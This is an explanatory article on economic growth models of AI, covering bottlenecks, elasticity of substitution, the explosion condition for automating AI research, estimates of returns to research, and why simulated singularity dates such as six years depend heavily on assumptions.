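# Economic growth models of AI with and without bottlenecks, and how to read their timelines

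## Growth models, automation and what counts as a bottleneck

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output rises as people, machines and knowledge accumulate. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, and economists built many of these models to explain that steadiness. Some economists now use the same equations to ask whether artificial intelligence could end it, and their answers differ widely. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), output becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research and automation reaches 5% in other sectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes cases in which there is little further growth even with a superintelligent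 machine. Much of the difference between such results comes from bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs whose scarcity limits total output however abundant the others become.

### Output, ideas and research

A production function is the formula that turns inputs into output. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses one of the simplest:

Y = A^σ · L

Here Y is output, L is the number of people making goods, A is the stock of ideas (designs, methods, software) and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Doubling L doubles Y, because a second identical factory with a second identical workforce makes as much as the first. Many people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program. Doubling both people and ideas therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Larger models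 add capital (K), the machines and buildings that firms pay for out of past output and that wear out with use.

Ideas need a formula of their own, the idea production function. In Charles Jones's version it reads

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: when it is below one, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whenever β is above zero there are diminishing returns to research, and each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the one before.

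The standard example is the computer chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones converts that into a β of about 0.2. He gets about 3 for the US economy as a whole, where research effort rose for decades while productivity growth stayed flat or fell. Many models instead use the returns to research, r, which is the percentage gain in a technology from 1% more cumulative research. If λ is one, r is 1/β, so it is about 5 for chips and a third for the economy. Doubling all the research ever done would then multiply chip density by 32 and economy-wide productivity by 1.26.

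These two formulas make up the theory of semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the ideas, so growth comes from inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as ideas get harder to find. To keep A growing at a constant rate, research effort has to rise fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If population and research staff both grow at rate n, the growth rate of output per person settles at λσn/β. Economists call this a balanced growth path, meaning that every variable grows at a constant rate, though the rates may differ. If n is 1% a year, λ and σ are 1, and β is 3, output per person grows by a third of 1% a year.

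US growth has been well above its long-run rate. Charles Jones attributes more than 80% of the growth since 1950 to better education, a rising share of people in research and a better use of talent and resources, none of which can continue indefinitely. AI matters in this theory because, if machines can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births.

### Slowing, steady and explosive growth

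One equation covers the paths that a growing quantity y can take:

dy/dt = y^(1−b)

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of y^(−b), and everything turns on the sign of b.

- If b is above zero, the growth rate falls as y rises. At b = 1, for example, y gains the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.
- If b is zero, the growth rate never changes, and y grows exponentially.
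- If b is below zero, the growth rate rises with y, and y reaches infinity on a finite date.

If b = −1 and growth starts at 3% a year, output first doubles after about 17 years, with later doublings taking about 8, 4 and 2 years. The waiting times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years. In general, the time until the singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, is one divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the size of b. At b = −0.1 the wait is 333 years, so two modellers who both expect growth to explode can differ by centuries about when.

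In a model of ideas, b depends on β and on how research effort changes as technology improves. With a fixed research staff, Charles Jones's formula gives b = β, which is positive, so progress slows. If machines do the research and a richer economy buys more of them, research effort rises along with technology and lowers b. Modellers call b < 0 the explosion condition.

In the strict sense, "explosive growth" means this finite-time case. Aghion and colleagues call it a Type II explosion and distinguish it from Type I, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite on every date. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a milder definition, counting growth as explosive once gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. No real economy will produce infinite output, so a model that predicts a singularity must stop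 describing the economy by the singularity date. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that such forecasts stretch growth models well beyond the range of data that supports them.

### Machines taking over tasks

Economists usually model AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over particular tasks from people. The simplest formal version goes back to Joseph Zeira in 1998. As Aghion and colleagues restate it, output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. People do a task until someone automates it, and from then on a unit of capital does it instead. If the tasks matter equally, the whole economy reduces to

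Y = A · K^f · L^(1−f)

where f is the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines perform. When A grows at rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − f). The division by 1 − f reflects a multiplier: better technology raises output, people invest part of the gain in machines, and the machines raise output again. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% if machines do a third of the tasks and 10% if they do nine-tenths.

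This formula does not fit history well. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, so the growth rate and the share of income going to owners of capital should both have risen, but they stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed an explanation, which is that people keep inventing new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead use an observation William Baumol made in 1967.

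Baumol noticed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones take up more of it, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* uses clothing as an example. In the nineteenth century the average family had one or two changes of clothes per person, and as clothes got cheaper people bought many more. By the middle of the twentieth century most American closets were full. As clothes got cheaper still, families spent the savings on health care, education and recreation, where much of the work still needs people. Farming's share of the economy has shrunk too, so a better way of growing corn would now barely raise national output. Overall growth then depends increasingly on whatever is, in Aghion and colleagues' phrase, "essential and yet hard to improve".

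### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a slow sector merely drags on growth or actually caps it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The usual way to write this down is the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution). For machines K and labour L it is

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on machines. The exponent ρ comes from the elasticity ε through ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, so it is negative when the elasticity is below one and approaches zero as the elasticity approaches one.

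If labour stays fixed while machines grow without limit, the effect on output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a · L^(1−a), which has the same form as Zeira's. Output rises for ever, though proportionally less than machines do. Below one, K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, so the machine term drops out of the sum and output levels off at (1 − a)^(1/ρ) · L. Only more labour, or more productive labour, can then raise output further.

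Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with an elasticity of substitution of zero. Someone with a thousand left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, and more left shoes would not make another. Most inputs can replace each other more easily than that, but if the elasticity is below one and one input is fixed, output still has a ceiling, though a higher one. The table applies the formula with equal weights and one unit of labour.

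| Units of machines | Output at elasticity 0 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
| without limit | 1 | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Baumol's pattern appears in the same arithmetic. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share of income going to machines starts at half, then falls to 9% with ten units of machines and 1% with a hundred, because machines become so plentiful that another one adds almost nothing to output. At an elasticity of one, their share stays at half however many machines there are.

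An economy can have several sectors without having a bottleneck. Suppose an economy makes food, clothing and medical care in equal measure, and food output rises a thousandfold while the other two stay constant. If the elasticity of substitution between the three is one, total output rises tenfold, and another thousandfold rise in food would raise it tenfold again. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output rises by only about half, and further growth in food adds almost nothing, because the other two sectors are bottlenecks. A model with a detailed list of industries, each with its own pace of research, may therefore have no bottlenecks at all.

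### Explosion and stagnation in one framework

Aghion and colleagues combine the two older ideas, using Zeira's tasks with an elasticity below one, so the tasks still left to people limit output. If automation stops at some share f, output approaches a ceiling however many machines are added, as in the table. The ceiling rises with f because, when machines take over a task, people move to the remaining ones and get more of them done. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machines could raise output to 4 times its unautomated level with half the tasks automated, and to 100 times with nine-tenths automated. An economy with bottlenecks can therefore keep growing as long as automation keeps raising the ceiling.

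In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it. Growth settles at a steady rate rather than accelerating, and capital's share of income levels off at around a third because the automated goods have become so cheap. On these assumptions, nearly complete automation is compatible with growth that looks quite ordinary.

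The same logic applies when machines take over research. With an elasticity below one, a single jump in the share of research tasks that machines perform raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, so long as ideas are getting harder to find. With an elasticity of one, the jump raises the growth rate permanently. Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three quantities that determine AI's effect on a research field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

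Explosions are possible in this framework too. If the elasticity is below one, they require machines to do every task. Under Cobb-Douglas a large enough fraction will do: Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines perform half the tasks in goods production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite in finite time, provided that ideas raise output strongly enough. (A step in the published proof was wrong, as Charles Jones has since noted on his own copy; Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

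The other extreme is stagnation. If a superintelligence drives productivity to infinity in some tasks but can do little for the rest, output depends on the rest. Growth may then nearly stop if those tasks cannot improve much. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest efficiency gains and are limited by thermodynamics. Economic growth did not speed up over that time, so enormous progress in one task need not speed up overall growth. This is weaker evidence about AI that could do most tasks, because people were still doing much of the work throughout those decades.

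Aghion and colleagues also list the difficulty of finding new ideas as a bottleneck. In their analogy, AI might produce better fishermen without adding fish to the pond. But this difficulty works through β and involves no scarce input, so a model can include it in full and still be bottleneck-free in the sense used here. Davidson and colleagues can therefore ask whether feedback loops overcome diminishing returns before they consider bottlenecks.

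### The limits at issue and how a modeller removes them

The dispute over AI and growth is mainly about three limits. Some tasks may continue to need people, either because machines cannot do them or because customers prefer a person, as many parents would for child care. AI systems also need computing power, both to run and to carry out experiments. Finally, chips, robots and factories all need energy. A modeller can remove any of these limits from a model in three ways, with different consequences.

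One way to model a scarce input is to set its elasticity of substitution with other inputs to one. The input then slows growth but cannot stop it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat land and other natural resources this way. When capital earns 33% of income, roughly its current share, long-run growth is about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress. If machines replace labour completely and land keeps a 5% share, the multiple rises to 20. Fixed land prevents the ever-accelerating growth that the model would otherwise produce, but growth is still more than ten times as fast as before. With an elasticity below one, land would eventually absorb all income and growth would end. Trammell and Korinek defend their choice by noting that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and that this share is not appreciably rising. That is reasonable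 evidence for the present, but an input with an elasticity below one would also earn little while it is plentiful, and its share would rise only once the other inputs had outgrown it.

Another way is to assume the input is abundant. Trammell and Korinek observe that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth, so in principle energy use could grow more than 5,000-fold before reaching that limit. Such an assumption may hold for five years but not for fifty. It may also fail at first and hold later, if sunlight is plentiful but power stations take years to build. It therefore has to be checked against the dates the model produces.

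The remaining way is to leave the input out of the model. Charles Jones's Y = A^σ · L has no term for chips or electricity. This omission is harmless in a model meant to explain why growth depends on population, but it matters much more if someone uses a similar model to predict the date of an AI-driven takeoff.

A single calculation can use all of these devices. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, workers and capital combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, and AI systems can replace any worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of the human brain's computing rate. They find that an economy investing a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year. The model holds the price of an AI worker fixed however many chips firms buy, includes energy only as part of that price,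 and leaves out land. They discuss these missing inputs separately, as objections, and name land, energy and capital among their reasons for not being confident that explosive growth will happen.

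## The bottleneck-free model: when automating research makes growth explode

In their calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology stands still and that AI systems can replace any worker. Davidson and colleagues instead assume that AI systems do only some of the work in each part of the economy, and that technology improves as people and machines do research. They ask whether automation can overcome diminishing returns to research, and how much automation that would take.

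Research usually has diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence of them in industries including agriculture and semiconductors, and past estimates for software and AI algorithms also show them. Growth can therefore explode only if research effort increases as technology improves.

Davidson and colleagues leave bottlenecks out at first to isolate this question. If growth did not explode in a model with both bottlenecks and diminishing returns, either could be the reason. They add bottlenecks later in the paper, as an extension. The working paper dates from May 2026, and *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, still cites that version.

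### Software, chips and AI labour

The model economy has four sectors. One produces goods and services. The other three do research: on AI software, on computing hardware, and on all other technology (general research, for short). AI systems can work in any of the four, and the amount of work they can supply is

AI labour = S · H · C

Here C is the number of chips, H is hardware quality (how much computing a chip of a given cost delivers), and S is software quality. Doubling any one of them doubles AI labour. Better software counts as a larger workforce because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, if a developer halves the computing power that a trained system needs for a task, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

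People and AI systems share the work in each sector. As in Zeira's model, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest:

labour input = (people)^(1−f) · (AI labour)^f

If AI does 20% of a sector's tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises the sector's labour input by 58%. Each further tenfold increase raises it by another 58%, without limit, even if the number of people stays the same. This follows from the Cobb-Douglas assumption, an elasticity of substitution of one, which makes the model bottleneck-free. The fraction of tasks AI does can differ between sectors, so the model has four fractions: fY for goods and services, fS for software research, fH for hardware research and fA for general research.

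Goods and services also need ordinary capital, such as buildings and machine tools:

Y = A · K^α · (labour input)^(1−α)

A is the level of general technology, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The three technologies S, H and A each follow Charles Jones's idea production function. Each has its own λ and β, and so its own returns to research, λ/β, written as rS, rH or rA.

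### Two feedback loops

Before AI does any work, this economy's only feedback loop runs between output and capital. The loop is weak because 1% more capital raises output by only α%. If capital earns 40% of income, that is 0.4%, so each round of the loop is less than half the size of the one before.

Automation creates a technological feedback loop. Better software and better chips mean more AI labour, some of that labour does research, and the research further improves software and chips. The loop runs across sectors as well as within them, because AI systems with better software can help design chips, which then run more AI systems.

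It also creates an economic loop. Once AI does part of the research, extra output can pay for extra research effort, which leads to better technology and still more output. The loop depends on machines because a country that doubles its income can buy twice as many chips but does not get twice as many people. It can move workers into research from other jobs, but only until it runs out of workers. The larger the share of tasks that machines do, the more research the same extra income buys.

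### The explosion condition

We can see when the loops are strong enough by tracing all the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour through the economy.

- Research input in software rises by fS%, and software quality eventually rises by fS·rS%.
- Hardware quality rises by fH·rH% in the same way.
- In goods and services, labour input rises by fY%. Output at first rises by less, but firms invest part of the gain in ordinary capital, and by the end output is also up by fY%.
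- General technology rises by fA·rA%. Investment magnifies this gain too, and output rises by fA·rA/(1−α)%.

If firms spend a constant share of output on chips, the number of chips rises by the same percentage as output. AI labour is the product of software quality, hardware quality and the number of chips, so their percentage gains add up. The initial 1% therefore leads to a further rise in AI labour, whose size is the sum of the four terms. Growth explodes if each round is larger than the one before:

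fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is 0.5, the rounds are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and AI labour ends up 2% higher instead of 1%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also allows for this outcome, in which AI that improves AI brings important progress without an explosion. If the sum is exactly one, growth settles at a steady rate.

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology, with 60% of income going to labour (1−α = 0.6). If AI does the same fraction f of tasks in every sector, the four terms add up to 7.53·f, which passes one when f is about 13%.

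In this model, growth can explode while people still do 87% of the work, because doubling labour input multiplies AI labour by much more than two. Suppose labour input doubles in every sector. Software quality doubles, hardware quality rises 32-fold (two to the fifth power), and output, once capital has caught up, rises 2.9-fold and pays for 2.9 times as many chips. AI labour is then 2 × 32 × 2.9, or about 185, times as large. With AI doing 13% of the tasks, that is just enough to double labour input again, so the cycle can repeat.

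The last step depends entirely on assuming an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same 13%, even unlimited AI labour would raise labour input by only about a third above its level without automation, and the second doubling would never happen. In the paper's extension to such economies, an explosion remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

### How much automation the condition requires

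The same calibration gives a threshold for each pattern of automation. The middle column below shows the sum of the four terms when AI does every task in the named sectors and none elsewhere.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum at full automation | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
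| Software research only | about 1 | about 100% |
| Goods and services only | 1 | more than 100% (steady growth at full automation) |
| General research only | 0.53 | out of reach |

Hardware research dominates these results. It supplies 5 of the 7.53 in the first row, because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. According to the column by Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. But the coefficients in the condition are 5 and 1, which imply a factor of five. The only ratio near ten is between hardware research and general research, at 5 to 0.53.

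The last two rows agree with an older result from Trammell and Korinek, who conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, since machines could then build more machines, while automating research might not do so on its own. In the condition, complete automation of general research brings the sum barely halfway to one, while complete automation of goods and services brings it to exactly one, so automating any research as well would make growth explode.

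Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. According to the column, using AI to automate 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Further automation raises growth more near the threshold because each extra task strengthens every round of the feedback loop, and the rounds there fade very slowly. A small error in measuring the automated share would therefore matter far more at 12% than at 3%.

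That share is hard to observe. It is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI performs in place of people, with each task weighted by how much it contributes to the result. Surveys of how many firms use AI don't measure this, and neither do counts of how much code AI writes. A programmer who writes code with AI's help may still decide what to build, test the result and fix what fails, and those tasks belong to the human share.

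### How well economists know the returns to research

The thresholds are only as useful as the estimates of r. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this method rough and present statistical alternatives, but they doubt that better statistics can make up for poor data. They report that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

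The hardware and general-technology values come from Bloom and colleagues. Only the hardware value matters much for the 13% result. Doubling the return to general research would lower that threshold to about 12%. Halving the return to hardware research would raise it to 20%, and hardware research alone would then need 40% automation instead of 20%. The chip record covers half a century, but it measures transistor density, and the model applies it to the computing power that AI systems get for their money. Research effort is also uncertain, because newly hired researchers may be less productive than average. If so, effort has grown more slowly than payroll, and the true return to hardware research is higher than 5.

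Computer chess is one source of evidence for software, because researchers can measure an engine's strength precisely. Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source engine updated frequently between 2013 and 2024, and measure progress by how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Research effort is harder to measure, because one could count only the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower r. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Much of the research behind neural networks took place outside chess programming, so counting only chess programmers makes their work look more productive than it was.

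Evidence from AI itself is more relevant but no easier to interpret. The column by Davidson and colleagues calibrates its model with a study of language models as well as with Bloom and colleagues. In that study, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard fell by about two-thirds a year, so training efficiency roughly tripled each year. If research effort also tripled, r is 1. If effort only doubled, r is about 1.6, and if it grew fivefold, r is about 0.7. An error in measuring research effort can therefore change whether the model predicts explosive growth.

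Computing power makes such a count especially difficult. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to train finished models, and according to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months. Counting only staff credits people with improvements that came partly from extra experiments, which makes the estimate of r too high.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put the return for frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, at 1.2 to 1.8. The newest estimate is lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses published rates of efficiency progress to calculate a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, calls this "on the knife-edge". His sources for the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and that rate accounts for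 45% of the uncertainty in his results, more than any other quantity he varies.

The table shows how the condition changes across these values of rS, with the other numbers as before. The last column gives the sum for the scenario Davidson and colleagues simulate, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Growth explodes if that sum is above one.

| Return to software research (rS) | Automation needed, software research only | Automation needed, all sectors equally | Sum with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
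|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | out of reach | 14% | 0.78 |
| 1 | about 100% | 13% | 1.33 |
| 1.07 | 93% | 13% | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 1.8 | 56% | 12% | 2.13 |
| 2.52 | 40% | 11% | 2.85 |

The threshold for automation across the whole economy hardly moves, because software is a small part of that sum, but the result for software alone changes completely. If rS is below 1, AI could take over every task in software research and progress would still slow down unless the supply of chips grew or the chips improved. If rS is 1.8, automating a little over half of the tasks would be enough to avoid that slowdown. The simulated scenario falls between these cases. It requires an rS of at least 0.67, which the central estimates satisfy and the low end of Tadepalli's interval does not.

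*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson works, reaches a similar view of software in words instead of equations. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, against about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and about 80% for a loop through producing more chips. These odds are personal judgements. They put chip production ahead of chip technology, whereas the calibrated condition gives hardware research far more weight than production, but software is the least certain of the three in both.

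Tadepalli finds a software-driven explosion in 49% of his simulations. This is close to Forethought's 50%, but his model is of a different kind, with a fixed supply of computing power and research tasks that complement one another. He also distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already perform, from capability gains, which let AI perform new ones. S combines the two. A model that treats all progress as extra workers implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the field's best scientist, which he finds implausible. In the condition above, a capability gain has to appear as a higher f, a number the modeller chooses.

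### Whether past returns would hold for a vast automated workforce

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe a world of human researchers, whose numbers have grown gradually. In the idea production function, doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.5, progress speeds up by 41% whether the number of researchers goes from 100 to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million.

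In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right for very large numbers. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can always make twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they will not double it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since parts of a training run depend on the results of earlier parts.

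He therefore adds to the model a technology for dividing and coordinating research, which limits how many researchers can do useful work at once. The limit rises as this technology improves, and the outcome depends on how fast. If it keeps up with the number of automated researchers, the standard result stands. If it rises more slowly than that number but faster than technology as a whole, growth can still explode, but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without raising it indefinitely.

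If r is too low for software to explode by itself, adding Trammell's ceiling to the model doesn't change that. But the ceiling may slow or prevent an explosion even when r is high enough, so estimates such as 1.2 or 1.8 are no longer sufficient to conclude that software would explode.

Automated researchers have advantages that could offset some of this. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and they may improve individually over time as well as grow in number. Trammell himself thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

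### Why the condition gives no date

The explosion condition determines whether an economy will eventually explode, but not when. An economy can meet the condition and still be far from exploding.

The condition links 13% automation to explosive growth but takes the automation shares as given, so anyone who wants a date needs a separate forecast of when AI will reach 13%.

How fast growth accelerates beyond the threshold also depends on quantities that are not in the threshold condition. In the software-only case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort rises in proportion to software quality, S. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* shows that the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. The pace of the acceleration depends on the difference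 λ − β, which r alone does not determine.

At a tenfold acceleration, a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. If λ is 1, software has to become about 180 times better before progress is that fast when r is 1.8, and a million times better when r is 1.2.

With b = β−λ, the previous section's formula gives the number of years until a singularity. The table assumes that software quality initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, a figure chosen for illustration.

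| r | λ | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 101 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 2.25 |

All four cases satisfy the explosion condition. The two with an r of 1.2 satisfy it by the same margin, but one takes twice as long because its researchers duplicate more of one another's work. Davidson and colleagues warn in their column that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback loops are only just strong enough. Their six-year figure comes from a separate simulation of a scenario well above the threshold, with a sum of 1.33.

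## How the bottleneck-free model arrives at six years

The six-year figure comes from a computer simulation of the four-sector economy. Davidson and colleagues start the economy at chosen growth rates, change its automation shares once, and calculate what happens next. In their later column, they call this an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" and describe their findings as a statement about possibility. The simulation still deserves a close look because six years is the figure most readers take from the paper, and that number depends on several inputs that don't affect whether growth explodes.

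### One shock and the path after it

Before the shock, people do every task in all four sectors, and the economy follows a balanced growth path. Software quality grows by 110% a year and hardware quality by 37%. Without the shock, both would keep growing at those rates forever.

In the main scenario, the automation shock then raises the share of software research that AI performs from zero to 100%, and its share of the tasks in hardware research, general research and the production of goods and services from zero to 5%. These shares stay fixed afterward, so people keep 95% of the tasks outside software research no matter how capable or numerous the AI systems become. All the later acceleration comes from the two feedback loops.

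The six years run from the shock, and the model doesn't predict when the shock will happen. If AI took over software research and 5% of everything else at once in 2030, the simulated singularity would fall in 2036; if it did so in 2045, the singularity would fall in 2051. Real automation would be gradual, and the loops would begin to work before it was complete. The wait could therefore be shorter than six years if counted from the day AI finished taking over software research, and much longer if counted from the day it began.

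Unlike the six-year simulation, which Anton Korinek also co-wrote, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses calendar years. It sets out three paths for 2026 to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is still far below the growth that counts as a singularity in the simulation.

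A simulation cannot compute infinite output, so Davidson and colleagues date the singularity to the moment when growth passes 200% a year, a rate at which the economy triples in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a much lower threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year.

### Five scenarios

Davidson and colleagues simulate several shocks. For each one, the table lists the date and the sum from the explosion condition, calculated using the returns to research given earlier. Growth explodes if the sum is above one.

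| Tasks AI performs after the shock | Sum in the explosion condition | Years from the shock to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 100% in every sector | 7.53 | about 1 |

The paper's running text swaps the 15% and 20% cases, so the higher share has the longer wait. That must be an error, since more automation strengthens every loop in the model. The note to the paper's figure has the order used here.

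Near the threshold, the dates are very sensitive to how much work AI does. If people still do a fifth of software research, the wait for the singularity grows from 6 years to 16. If AI does 15% of tasks everywhere instead of 20%, the wait grows from 9 years to 16, and at the threshold of about 13%, the singularity never comes. Nobody can currently measure an economy's automation share to within five percentage points.

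A larger sum does not always mean an earlier date, either. Automating 20% of every sector gives a sum of 1.51, compared with 1.33 in the main scenario, but the singularity arrives three years later. This is because hardware research supplies 1.0 of the 1.51, while software research supplies 1.0 of the 1.33 in the main scenario, and software starts out growing three times as fast as hardware. The sum measures how much each round of the loop eventually returns, but not how long a round takes.

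The six-year date also depends on hardware progress. With a return to software research of 1, software progress would not accelerate if automated researchers ran on a fixed stock of unchanging chips, because each improvement adds researchers but makes the next improvement harder to find by the same proportion. Hardware quality, however, improves by 37% a year, so about every two years it doubles the number of AI researchers that the same number of chips can run. If λ is 1, meaning that researchers do not duplicate one another's work, the pace of software progress also doubles about every two years, even before AI affects chip design. A good part of the speed-up in the main scenario therefore comes from assuming that chips continue to improve at their present rate.

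### What the economy looks like as it passes 200%

In the main scenario, output is tripling every year even though people still do 95% of the work of producing goods and services. For AI to have so large an effect through only 5% of the tasks, AI labour has to grow extremely fast.

The terms of the explosion condition can be used to estimate roughly how fast AI labour would have to grow. With 5% automation, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by 0.05% through the production of goods and services, and by about another 0.03% through general technology. To triple output in a year, AI labour would therefore have to increase around a millionfold in that year, or even more if buildings and machine tools could not keep pace.

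No economist has data on what happens to an economy when the labour available for one-twentieth of its tasks grows a millionfold in a year. The simulation produces an answer only because it assumes an elasticity of one. That assumption may be a fair approximation for the first tenfold increase in AI labour, but by the end of the simulated path the result depends entirely on it.

The same difficulty arises with research. The simulation doesn't limit how much research can usefully be done in parallel. Trammell does, and he calls the usual case for expecting an explosion incomplete, "especially for forecasting its timing". His objection matters most just before the singularity, when the number of researchers grows fastest. Early on, they may have plenty of separate problems to work on.

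### Why the starting speed matters so much

A single equation shows where such dates come from:

dS/dt = g · S^(1+e)

S is the level of software, starting at 1, g is its growth rate at the start, and e measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. This is the earlier equation for slowing, steady and explosive growth, with b = −e and a starting rate added. The growth rate at any moment is g·S^e, and software becomes infinite at time

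t = 1/(e·g)

The sign of e determines whether software explodes, but the date depends equally on the size of e and on g, the initial growth rate. If e = 0.2, software that starts out growing by 10% a year explodes after 50 years, while software that starts at 50% a year explodes after 10. Someone who knew the exact strength of the feedback could therefore still be wrong about the date by 40 years.

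The next table shows both cases up to the explosion. The level of software depends only on the fraction of the time to the explosion that has passed, so both cases share one software column.

| Fraction of the wait that has passed | Level of software | Growth rate, starting at 10% | Growth rate, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10% (year 0) | 50% (year 0) |
| half | 32 | 20% (year 25) | 100% (year 5) |
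| three-quarters | 1,024 | 40% (year 37.5) | 200% (year 7.5) |
| nine-tenths | 100,000 | 100% (year 45) | 500% (year 9) |
| 99% | 10 billion | 1,000% (year 49.5) | 5,000% (year 9.9) |

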